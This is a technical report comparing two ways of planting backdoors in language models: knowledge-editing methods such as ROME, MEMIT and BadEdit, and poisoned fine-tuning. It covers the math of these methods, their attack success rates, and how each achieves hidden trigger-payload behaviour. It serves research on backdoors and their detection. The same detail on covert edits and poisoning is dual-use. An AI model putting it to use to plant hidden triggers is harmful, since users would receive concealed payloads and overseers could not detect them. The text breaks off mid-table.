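# Backdoors written by knowledge editing and backdoors learned through fine-tuning: how their mechanisms compare

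## Backdoors and the two ways of putting one into a language model

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The payload is something users would not expect, and on other input the model works normally. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes them as dormant during normal testing. This makes them hard to find from outside, because a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never type it.

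There are two main ways to put a backdoor into a language model. An attacker can slip poisoned examples into the training data, so that the model learns the backdoor during training. Or someone with access to the finished model can compute a change to a few of its weight matrices and write it in directly, using methods that researchers developed for correcting single facts. The resulting backdoors can look the same from the outside, but it is much less clear whether they work the same way inside the model.

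One of the more closely studied backdoors is harmless. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, trained a family of English–French language models and planted two triggers in them as a test bed for safety research. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. The models normally continue English text in English, but they switch to French if the text ends with the first sequence and to German if it ends with the second. Because the payload is only a change of language, researchers can study it without training a harmful model, and a language-identification program can check whether the switch happened.

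The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is its attack success rate (ASR), which *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of triggered prompts that elicit the target behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 98.9% for a trigger that makes the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model switch to French. ASR means little without the rate at which the target behaviour appears when the trigger is absent, because a model that always wrote French would also score 100%. Many backdoors are weaker than the Gaperon one. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained GPT-2 Medium to turn toxic on a trigger phrase and got an ASR of 29%, compared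 with a 3% rate of toxic output on untriggered text.

A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list long templates, themes and numerical input vectors that correspond to no actual word, and they suggest thinking of triggers as a class of conditional patterns. Most studies of models' internals still use words or short phrases.

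### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. The Gaperon model that Kulumba and colleagues studied has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, what an early layer writes can remain there until a much later layer uses it.

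Each layer has two halves. The first is a set of attention heads, the only components that move information from one position to another. A head compares the current position with earlier ones, gives each of them a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the current position's stream. Because heads never draw on later positions, only the last position has access to the whole input, and the model predicts the next token from there. No position holds information about all of a multi-token trigger, such as the nine-token French one, until attention has brought it together.

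The second half is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. It multiplies its input x by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

MLP(x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

Many recent models add a third, gating matrix on the input side, but the second half of the formula stays the same. Without the nonlinearity, the original two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. The nonlinearity also means a number in the middle of the MLP can stay near zero for most inputs and become large for a few, which is roughly what a trigger detector has to do.

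In knowledge-editing research, the input to W₂, f(W₁x), is called the key, and the output is called the value. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which applied knowledge editing to backdoors, illustrates this with the fact that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple, where the key represents "CEO of Apple" and the value leads to "Tim Cook". Editing methods use the working assumption that MLPs store facts as such pairs, but an edit can succeed even if this is an incomplete description of MLPs.

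After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model produces the French payload by giving French tokens higher logits than English ones.

### Poisoned data and knowledge edits

Backdoor research began with image classifiers. In 2017, Gu and colleagues (BadNets) showed that training could plant a trigger that forced a chosen output and left behaviour on other images largely unchanged. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trace how this work extended to triggers in text, then to instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests) and to models with safety training. The method has stayed much the same. To create a fine-tuned backdoor, the attacker mixes examples that pair the trigger with the payload into a larger set of ordinary examples, and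 training proceeds as usual. Gradient descent, which adjusts every trainable weight in small steps to reduce error, finds weights that fit both kinds of example. Nobody specifies where in the network the backdoor should go.

The Gaperon triggers don't quite fit this group, because their poisoned examples were in the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language. There was never a clean, finished Gaperon model before the backdoor was added. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also used a language switch, from English to German, as a test case that could be measured during pretraining.

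Researchers first developed knowledge editing to update outdated facts one at a time, because retraining a model is expensive. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published two such methods, ROME and MEMIT. According to *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), ROME came with a procedure for locating the parts of a GPT-type model that it relies on to recall a fact. ROME then altered the fact with a rank-one update to an MLP in the middle layers. Such an update responds to a single direction in the key and adds a single direction to the value. MEMIT extended the approach to many facts at once.

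Two years later BadEdit treated a backdoor as an edit of this kind, with the trigger in place of a fact's subject and the payload in place of its object. Part of the motive was to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. When Li and colleagues planted a sentiment backdoor in GPT-2 XL by poisoned fine-tuning, the model's score on an unrelated question-answering task fell by 25 to 29%. They point out, however, that a trigger is not quite like the subject of a fact. One example can be enough to edit a fact, because its subject is definite, but a trigger has to work in any text, and the surrounding text changes the vector at the trigger's position, so there is no single key for it. BadEdit therefore derives several key–value pairs from different texts and solves for a matrix change that fits them while disturbing the existing pairs as little as possible. In this report, "edited backdoor" means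 a backdoor written in this way.

Editing methods of this type resemble fine-tuning in that they also involve optimisation. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) presents them as an unusual, two-step form of fine-tuning. The first step finds a vector that the MLP should return, and the second fits the matrix to that vector by least squares. However, the person making the edit chooses the matrices beforehand and leaves every other weight unchanged, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning any trainable weight can change.

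The two methods also require different access. Fine-tuning requires influence over the training data, while knowledge editing requires write access to the weights. In tests for their survey of fine-tuning security, Li, Liu and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that succeed on earlier models are less effective on modern open ones. This complicates any comparison, because differences between an edited backdoor in GPT-2 XL and a trained one in a newer model may be due to the models rather than the methods.

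### Tools for looking inside

Ablation switches off a component by replacing its output with zero, or with its average over other inputs. The experimenter then checks whether the payload still appears. If it disappears, the backdoor needed that component, but the model's other abilities may have needed it too. For example, when Lamparth and Reuel ablated the modules in GPT-2's first layer, the model stopped producing coherent language.

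Activation patching compares two runs, one with the real trigger and one in which noise or a look-alike phrase replaces it. The experimenter copies a single component's activation from the first run into the second and measures how far the output moves towards the payload. Kulumba and colleagues express this as a percentage, where 0 means no movement and 100 means the copied activation restores the whole effect. However, Lamparth and Reuel called their patching results in small test models inconclusive, because inserting a foreign activation caused so much disruption.

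A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for instance to tell French text from English at each layer. It shows what information can be read from the activations at a given layer. Only an intervention such as ablation can establish whether the model uses that information.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, or to one component's output, as though the model ended there. The result shows which tokens already score highest at that point. The lens can miss a signal that only a later layer converts into token predictions.

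Several recent studies use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers can then ablate or amplify one feature at a time. Antoun and colleagues used this method on the Gaperon triggers and found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing those features rarely stopped the language switch. Even within one backdoor, the features that identify the trigger need not be the ones that control the behaviour.

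### Three jobs, each constructed or reused

Kulumba and colleagues argue that any triggered behaviour, whatever the payload, requires the model to detect the trigger, carry a signal through the intermediate layers, and redirect its output. A single component could perform more than one of these tasks. For example, an edited MLP matrix might respond to the trigger and, in the same multiplication, write the vector that leads to the payload.

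A backdoor may do each of the three jobs with machinery that the training or the edit created (construction) or with machinery that the pretrained model already had (reuse). In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined almost exactly this distinction in the Gaperon models. They found that the attention heads that matter for the triggers overlap substantially with those that encode the output language in ordinary text, and concluded that the triggers reuse existing language components. The overlap is good evidence of shared machinery but weaker evidence about which came first, since these models learned French and the triggers in the same training run.

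The French example shows why how much a backdoor reuses could differ from job to job. A bilingual model can already write French, so a backdoor needs only a way to set off that ability. There is no reason to expect a model to already have a detector for an arbitrary string of Latin words, but it does have general machinery for assembling tokens into words, and a detector could build on that. Reuse is therefore likely to be a matter of degree and to depend on the payload, since a backdoor would have to construct more if its payload were something the model could not do before.

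The editing method determines part of how an edited backdoor works. Editing changes only the chosen matrices, so the components that compute the key before them and act on the value after them are the same as in the pretrained model, though they may now receive inputs that did not occur in training. How much of the backdoor's computation the edited matrices perform is an open question. Fine-tuning, by contrast, may change every layer slightly, and it takes experiments to find out which changes the backdoor depends on.

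Results about fine-tuned backdoors may not apply to edited ones. Lamparth and Reuel traced their fine-tuned backdoors mainly to MLPs in the early layers, and knowledge edits also change MLPs, but this overlap does not show that the two kinds share a mechanism. Lamparth and Reuel write that their understanding of poisoned fine-tuning "does not apply to surgical backdoor attacks", and give as an example local matrix edits to MLPs with tools like ROME. This statement limits the scope of their claims, but it is not an experimental finding that edited backdoors work differently.

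Hardly any studies have compared the two kinds of backdoor directly, by putting both into one model with the same trigger and payload and tracing each from input to output. Wang, Lu and Li (2026) partly do this in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*. They gave a small Qwen model the same trigger and payload by poisoned fine-tuning and by direct changes to the weights. Both versions reached an ASR of 100%, although the direct changes altered well under 1% of the weights and fine-tuning altered nearly all of them. But another language model made the direct changes by following written instructions, not by using a method like ROME, and Wang and colleagues give no verified account of how either version works inside the model.

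Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of backdoor inside a model. They took sparse-autoencoder features shared by several fine-tuned backdoors in Qwen3-8B and tested them on two further backdoors that made the model misjudge a text's sentiment, one created by fine-tuning and the other by BadEdit. Suppressing a single feature cut the ASR of the fine-tuned backdoor by 96% and that of the edited one by 42%. The best single feature for telling triggered from clean prompts scored 0.846 on the fine-tuned backdoor and 0.523 on the edited one (0.5 is chance). They interpret these results as partial overlap and add that weight editing may also use mechanisms of its own.

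That reading seems fair, but the test could not have identified a feature peculiar to edited backdoors, because all the shared features came from fine-tuned ones. The paper also does not state whether the two sentiment backdoors had the same trigger, and a feature that both depend on could lie anywhere between the trigger and the answer. Any more specific comparison of edited and fine-tuned backdoors has to draw on separate studies, which usually use different models and payloads.

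## How a knowledge edit writes a backdoor into the weights

Edited backdoors are easier to analyse mathematically than fine-tuned ones, because a formula produces the change to the weights. Researchers developed the formula for other purposes, first to change what an image generator draws and then to correct facts in language models. BadEdit uses a version that handles many keys at once. The simplest version to start with is ROME, which handles one key.

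### The second MLP matrix as a memory

In the MLP formula given earlier, the second matrix turns a key into a value. From here on, W stands for that matrix. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that many editing studies use, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600, so W has about 10 million weights.

Any matrix can store key–value pairs. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, start from the easiest case, in which all keys have length one and are at right angles to each other. Then this matrix stores every pair without error:

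W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A row times a column, such as k₁ᵀk₂, is a single number (the dot product), while a column times a row, such as v₁k₁ᵀ, is a matrix. Multiplying W by k₁ gives exactly v₁, because the dot products of k₁ with all the other keys are zero.

This method works only while there are no more pairs than numbers in a key, because beyond that no further key can be at right angles to all the others. When keys overlap, the best matrix W minimizes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖², where the columns of K and V are the keys and values. Bau and colleagues treated a layer of an image generator as a memory of this kind and overwrote single entries. One such change made the generator draw treetops instead of tower tops in every new image, not just in the example they had edited.

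### Deriving ROME's update

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, carried the method over to language models. The aim is a new matrix W′ that returns a chosen value v\* for a chosen key k\* and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k\* = v\*

The solution takes four steps.

1. Suppose pretraining left W at the best fit to the old pairs. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.
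2. The constraint on k\* adds one term to this equation for the new matrix: W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Here Λ is a vector, still unknown, with as many numbers as a value.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. With C = KKᵀ, what remains is (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.
4. Putting this into W′k\* = v\* fixes the unknown vector: Λ = r / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), where r = v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the wanted value and the one W returns now.

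The complete update is

W′ = W + r(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Nobody knows which keys and values a pretrained MLP holds, if it holds any. But V has dropped out of the equation, and K appears only in C, the uncentred covariance of the keys. Anyone with the model can estimate C by running ordinary text through it. Meng and colleagues used 100,000 key vectors from Wikipedia articles, taken from every token, not only from the names of things.

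Step 1 is doubtful as a description of pretraining, which doesn't train MLPs to solve least-squares problems. Editing research still uses it as a working assumption, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) does in its account of MEMIT. But the formula does not depend on it. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) states the goal as finding a new matrix that gives the old keys the same outputs as before, whatever those outputs were. This means minimising ‖W′K − WK‖², which gives the same update. ROME's algebra would therefore work on a matrix that stored nothing resembling facts. This helps explain why the method carries over to backdoors, and it is also a reason not to treat a successful edit as proof of how the model stores knowledge.

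### What the covariance does

For any key k, the edit adds the following to the matrix's output:

r × s(k), where s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

So the edit always adds the same vector r, and only the amount s(k) depends on the input. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes ROME's change as one column vector times one row vector. In a backdoor, the row would detect the trigger and the column would carry the payload's signal. Bau and colleagues point out that the row's direction depends only on the key and on C, so someone who wanted a different payload for the same trigger would change only the column.

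An example with two-number keys shows why the editor includes C. Suppose there are a hundred ordinary keys, with a typical size of 1 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, and no correlation between the two. Then C is the diagonal matrix diag(100, 1). Let the trigger's key be k\* = (1, 1), which is the usual size on the first axis and ten times the usual size on the second. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.01, 1) and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 1.01. The last column of the table shows the result if the editor left C out and used the plain dot product with k\*.

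| Key | Share of r with C | Share of r without C |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger, (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same trigger in another context, (1.5, 0.9) | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| An ordinary key of typical size, (1, 0.1) | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| A very large ordinary key, (10, 0) | 0.10 | 5.00 |

Without C, the large ordinary key would receive five times as much of the payload vector as the trigger does. Dividing by C gives less weight to directions that ordinary keys already use heavily, so the edit responds almost entirely to what is unusual about the trigger. The second row, which is just as important for a backdoor, shows that the edit still delivered most of r when context changed the trigger's key, because the key moved mostly along the common axis, where movement has little effect.

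One limitation is that the edit adds no threshold. The share of r is proportional to the key, so in the example a key of (0.5, 0.5) would get half of r and (2, 2) would get twice r. Any sharp on–off behaviour has to come from the nonlinearity before W or from the layers after it.

C also protects only the keys in the sample used to compute it. A direction that Wikipedia text rarely uses appears free to change, even though source code, for example, might use it often. Gupta and colleagues note that for GPT-2 XL, C has an inverse only if the sample contains at least 6,400 independent keys, which 100,000 tokens comfortably exceed.

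Meng and colleagues tested this with real keys by writing 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. On reworded prompts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one 96% of the time. On related subjects that shared the original fact, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. They also tried ordinary gradient descent on the same type of matrix in a single layer. It did nearly as well on reworded prompts (88%) but left only 40% of the related subjects correct. This fits the idea that C prevents spillover, but it isn't a clean test because the two methods also edited different layers.

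### Where the key and the value come from

ROME gets k\* by running text that ends with the subject through the unedited model and recording the key at the subject's last token. Earlier words shift this vector, so Meng and colleagues average it over a few dozen short random openings. Without these openings, their combined score for success, rewording and specificity fell from 89.2 to 86.1, and longer openings barely improved it. The pretrained layers compute the key without any further training, so an edited backdoor depends on them to turn the trigger's tokens into a recognisable vector.

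ROME has to search for v\*, because no existing text makes the model produce a vector for a fact it hasn't learned. It replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector, runs the rest of the model, and measures the probability of the wanted answer. Gradient descent then adjusts the trial vector to raise this probability, while every weight stays fixed. A second term in the objective penalises changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that an edit placing the Space Needle in Paris doesn't also change the model's description of it as a tower.

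ROME therefore uses gradient descent, but only to fit the value to the pretrained layers that follow. One sample text shows how much those layers can contribute. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond, which the edit did not mention. This is a single generated sentence, and other samples were less clear-cut, but it would be hard to explain if the edit had only made the model repeat the word "Scotland".

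Edits of this type work in one direction. A model edited to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" has not learned to name the Space Needle when asked about Paris. That would take a second edit. This is a defect when correcting facts, but it doesn't weaken a backdoor, which only has to produce the payload when given the trigger.

Reading keys and searching for values both require running the model, but changing weights directly doesn't always. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a language model wrote backdoors into weights without task data, forward passes or gradients.

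### Spreading the change over several layers

ROME inserts one pair. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which is designed to insert thousands and differs from ROME in two ways.

The first difference is that MEMIT no longer requires the new pairs to fit exactly. It adds their squared errors to those of the old pairs and minimises the total. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the gaps between wanted and current values, the change to one matrix is

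Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The overall size of C matters in MEMIT, where a larger C gives the old keys more weight relative to the new ones. In ROME's formula it cancels, because C appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Meng and colleagues compute C by averaging kkᵀ over sampled text and multiplying by a constant, typically 15,000.

With a single new key, the formula delivers a share q / (1 + q) of r, where q = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. In the two-number example q is 1.01, so the trigger would receive about half of r instead of all of it. If someone used the ordinary key (1, 0.1) as a trigger, q would be 0.02 and the edit would deliver only 2% of r. An edit that balances old keys against new ones delivers little of r to a new key that resembles the old ones.

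For single facts in real models, the compromise seems to reduce performance only slightly. When Gupta and colleagues restricted ROME and MEMIT to one layer, ROME scored 89.6 overall on GPT-2 XL and MEMIT scored 89.5. The largest gap was in Llama-2 7B, where success on reworded prompts was 97% with ROME and 92% with MEMIT.

MEMIT's other change is to spread the edit across several consecutive layers. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) gives the purpose as avoiding overburdening any one layer, and Meng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. Spreading the edit is possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so several small additions can sum to one large one.

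MEMIT starts at the last layer of the chosen range, where a search like ROME's finds the vector that the residual stream should contain. It then measures the gap between this vector and the current one. With three layers, it updates the first to close a third of the gap, the second to close half of what remains, and the third to close the rest. If every layer hit its target and nothing else changed, each would close a third of the original gap.

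Editing one layer changes the input to all later ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for recomputing both the keys and the remaining gap after every layer's update. The second layer's key, for example, is computed after the first layer has been edited. Recomputing also lets later layers correct some of the shortfall left by earlier ones, though any shortfall in the last layer remains.

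MEMIT performs much better than ROME at scale. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, 97% of the new facts were the model's top answer, compared with 21% when ROME inserted them one after another. But MEMIT can handle smaller batches without spreading the edits over several layers. Gupta and colleagues, who treat spreading as a separate step that could also be added to ROME, found that MEMIT in a single layer could handle batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. A backdoor needs only a few dozen pairs, so capacity is probably not a reason to spread it over several layers.

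### What BadEdit adds

BadEdit applies MEMIT's type of update to three consecutive layers, in the middle of GPT-2 XL or the early part of GPT-J. Li and colleagues chose these layers based on where earlier work had located factual recall. BadEdit changes the same matrix as ROME, although the two papers swap the labels for the MLP's matrices, and it uses the same kind of Wikipedia statistics for C. It differs in which pairs it inserts and how it inserts them.

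Averaging the key over a few dozen openings is enough for a fact's subject but not for a trigger, which has to work in any text. In the example, context doesn't always move a key along the common axis. If it moved the trigger's key from (1, 1) to (1, 0.3), a single-key edit would deliver only about 0.3 of r. BadEdit therefore places the trigger at a random position in each of fifteen short texts and records a separate key at each of those positions. For each text, it also searches for the value vector that makes the target output most likely. An update that has to fit all fifteen key-value pairs must respond to what the trigger's keys have in common.

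BadEdit also makes an edit for the same texts without the trigger. In these clean pairs the key comes from the end of the text's subject, and the value is one that makes the correct answer more likely. The purpose is to stop the backdoor from damaging the task it is attached to. The total change is the sum of a backdoor part and a clean part:

Δ = R_b K_bᵀ(C + K_b K_bᵀ)⁻¹ + R_c K_cᵀ(C + K_c K_cᵀ)⁻¹

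where b marks the backdoor pairs and c the clean ones. This is not quite what one would get by fitting all the pairs together, since each part ignores the other's keys. A joint fit would have C + K_b K_bᵀ + K_c K_cᵀ inside both inverses. The clean pairs thus pull the model towards correct answers but don't directly restrain the backdoor part. That restraint comes mainly from C, and from the simple fact that a text without the trigger usually has no position where a trigger-like key appears.

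BadEdit's last addition is to edit in batches. Li and colleagues found that inserting all the pairs in one step gave a lower ASR, which they attribute to conflicting information from the different texts. Dividing the pairs into five batches brought ASR close to 100%. BadEdit computes each batch's keys and values on the model already edited by the previous batches, so a later batch can correct earlier errors or complete unfinished edits.

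The number of batches mattered most when the trigger was an everyday word. In Li and colleagues' sentiment task, two such words had an ASR below 6% with two batches and about 90% with five, while rare words reached at least 95% in both cases. They suggest that common words have well-learned representations that are hard to tie to a new output. The formula offers a compatible explanation. The keys of common words are well represented in C, so each update delivers only a small share of the required change, as with the 2% above, and repeated updates add up. Nobody has tested this explanation by measuring the keys.

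### Low rank, but not rank one

BadEdit changes a matrix by adding a sum of terms, each with one key, and each key adds at most one to the rank of the change. With fifteen triggered texts and fifteen clean ones, the change has a rank of at most 30 in each of the three layers. The limit is 20 for the sentiment task, because Li and colleagues used only five clean texts there. Unlike a single ROME edit, this kind of backdoor is therefore not a rank-one change. It is still very restricted, since the matrix can have a rank of up to 1,600 in GPT-2 XL.

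The update has at most thirty directions, and the effective number may be lower. All fifteen triggered keys come from the same trigger and all their values lead to the same payload, so a few directions could account for most of the change. In earlier work on image generators by Bau and colleagues, an edit that covers several keys has one update direction per key, and they could make such edits more specific by reducing the number of directions.

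A low-rank edit generally changes every weight in a matrix, because multiplying a column by a row fills the whole matrix. Li and colleagues count about 31 million weights altered by BadEdit in GPT-2 XL, roughly 2% of the model, which is the number of weights in three matrices of about 10 million each. But at rank 30, about 240,000 numbers are enough to describe the change to one of these matrices.

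### How well the edit does its job

In GPT-2 XL, the sentiment backdoor reached an attack success rate of 100%. The model's accuracy on untriggered reviews stayed at 57.8%, but this is weak evidence that the edit left normal performance intact, because 57.8% is not far above guessing in a task with two answers. The test with a few worked examples in the prompt gives stronger evidence, with accuracy at 86.1% both before and after the edit. On unrelated question answering, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 44.5% to 44.3%. Poisoned fine-tuning did far more damage in the same experiments.

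The stored values probably reflect both particular words and their meaning, in a mixture that varies with the task and the model. When Li and colleagues changed the label that the sentiment prompt called for from "Negative" to "Bad", the ASR in GPT-2 XL dropped from 100% to 61%. This suggests that the values are tied partly to the word, because the choice of label should have mattered less if the edit had written a general instruction to judge the text unfavourably. A similar substitution in a news-topic task lowered the ASR by only 4 percentage points in GPT-2 XL, but by 27 in GPT-J.

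In the conversational backdoor, the edit raised the probability that a reply would open with a fixed expression of dislike for whatever the user asked about, and the pretrained model generated the rest of the payload. Li and colleagues report that some continuations went on to racist abuse, which the edit's target did not contain. An edit can apparently trigger much more text than it specifies, as long as the model already tends to continue that way.

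It is less clear whether the approach extends to payloads without such a convenient opening. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues (a different group) note that BadEdit was tested mainly on classification, fact editing and the sentiment of replies. They consider more complex generation and other forms of trigger an open question.

### A concept as the trigger

Earlier editing attacks mostly linked individual words to fixed outputs. *Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025) builds on ROME, but its trigger is a topic or idea rather than a particular word, and its payloads can be more complex behaviours.

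The method replaces the averaged key of a word with a direction in the model's activations that represents the concept. A single rank-one edit connects this direction to the payload. BadEdit needed many keys because a word's vector varies with context, whereas a concept direction already summarises many contexts. The model gained most of its ability to recognise the trigger in pretraining, when it learned to represent the concept, and the edit adds only the connection to the payload.

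C should matter here for the same reason as in ROME. An estimate from too few samples would miss directions that ordinary keys use, and the edit would probably apply part of r to unrelated text. The lack of a threshold should also have a more visible effect than with a rare word, which is either in the text or not. A text can be about a concept to any degree, and by the formula the edit's response should rise with the concept's strength.

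## How poisoned fine-tuning writes a backdoor into the weights

No formula gives the total change that poisoned fine-tuning makes to the weights, but each step of gradient descent changes a matrix in much the same way as a ROME edit.

### The poisoning loss

Each clean training example is a prompt x with a normal response y. Each poisoned one is a prompt x′ that contains the trigger, with the payload as its response y′. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, write the goal of training as choosing the weights θ that minimise

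average of L(f(x), y) over clean examples + λ × average of L(f(x′), y′) over poisoned examples

Here f is the model with weights θ, L measures how badly the model predicts the response, and λ sets how much the poisoned examples count. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, uses the same objective.

Neither term would produce a backdoor alone. The clean term is ordinary fine-tuning. With only the poisoned term, a model could reach a low loss by producing the payload on every input, so it needs the clean examples to learn to produce the payload only when the trigger is present. For example, in the fine-tuning experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues wanted a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them, so for every poisoned request they added a harmful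 request without the trigger, answered with a refusal.

Mixing clean and poisoned examples into one data set has the same effect as choosing λ. If a tenth of the examples are poisoned, λ is 1/9. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples affects the attack's success far more than their share of the data. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the ASR for a given number of poisoned ones.

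This is consistent with the formula, which describes where training would end up, not how quickly it gets there. Each poisoned example moves the weights a little towards the payload, and clean examples without the trigger may do little to reverse that. In separate pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the group of examples used for one gradient step, and found that the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data.

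### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, gradient descent can change every weight in the model. A common and cheaper alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + sBA

The scale s is fixed. A has only a few rows, and B has the same number of columns. The rank of the change can't exceed that number, which was 16 in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

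For one of the large MLP matrices in GPT-2 XL, LoRA with a rank of 16 trains 128,000 numbers instead of about 10 million. BadEdit's change to the same matrix can have a rank of up to 30. A LoRA backdoor can therefore have a lower rank in each matrix than an edited one, so low rank alone does not indicate that someone used an editing method. However, LoRA usually changes many more matrices.

The number of changed weights isn't a good guide either. When Wang and colleagues backdoored their small Qwen model, full fine-tuning changed 99.84% of the weights. LoRA changed 96.66%, because its update BA fills the whole matrix, as a low-rank edit does. But full fine-tuning on clean news articles changed more than 99.99%. These counts mostly reflect the training method, and only a small part of the change may be related to the trigger.

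### A gradient step is also an outer product

Take a matrix that turns a key k into an output z = Wk. The weight in row i and column j multiplies the key's j-th number and affects only the output's i-th number. Let δ be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to z, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each output. By the chain rule, the derivative for that one weight is δᵢkⱼ. Putting all the weights together gives

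∂L/∂W = δkᵀ

A plain gradient step with learning rate η is then

W′ = W − ηδkᵀ

This has the same form as a ROME edit, with kᵀ as the row and −ηδ as the column.

The change is rank-one only if a single token position contributes. For a whole text, the gradient is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per token. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) proved that the gradient's rank can't exceed the number of tokens. In 100 prompts run through GPT-2 and Llama-2 models, the two were almost always equal. The exception was the last MLP layer, where the rank was one because only the final token's prediction entered the loss. *DAGER* (2024), a paper on recovering private text from gradients, applies the same rule to the query, key and value matrices in attention. The argument holds for any linear layer and doesn't depend on MLPs storing facts.

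However, most tokens contribute little. When Katz and colleagues computed gradients for new facts in GPT-2 XL, the error vectors were large mainly at the fact's subject in the early layers and at the prompt's last token in somewhat later layers, and they were close to zero for most other tokens. A trigger in a poisoned example might have the same role as the subject, but Katz and colleagues studied only facts.

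### Where the error signal comes from

ROME searches for its column, whereas backpropagation computes the column in a gradient step directly, working backwards through the layers from the model's output. At the output, the derivative of the loss with respect to the target token's score is that token's current probability minus one, which is negative. For every other token, the derivative is the token's current probability. Subtracting the gradient therefore raises the target's score and lowers the others, with the largest reductions for the most probable tokens.

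Katz and colleagues applied the logit lens to the error vectors in earlier layers and found the target token there too. In most layers, it was among the tokens that the gradient step would promote most. They describe the step's effect on an MLP as "imprint and shift". The step adds or subtracts copies of the current input in the first matrix, which changes how strongly its neurons respond to similar input, and shifts the second matrix's output towards the target.

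The two kinds of column are closely related. ROME searches for a value by following the same δ, apart from an extra term that protects the subject's description, but it writes the result into the matrix only once, when the search ends. Fine-tuning updates the matrix after every step, so it computes the next δ on a model that has already changed.

### Doing without the covariance

The bigger difference lies in the row, because a gradient step uses the trigger's key as it is, without ROME's correction by C⁻¹.

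In the two-number example from the previous section, a step that adds r(0.5, 0.5) to the matrix is just big enough to give the trigger's key, (1, 1), the whole payload vector r. The large ordinary key, (10, 0), then receives 5r, as it did when the editor left out C.

Clean examples have to train this away. Suppose the next step uses the ordinary key, whose output should have stayed the same, and is big enough to cancel the error completely. This also removes half of what the trigger received, so training has to return to the trigger, and so on:

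| Step | Row that multiplies r | Trigger receives | Ordinary key receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 r | 5.00 r |
| 2. Ordinary key | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 r | 0 |
| 3. Trigger | (0.25, 0.75) | 1.00 r | 2.50 r |
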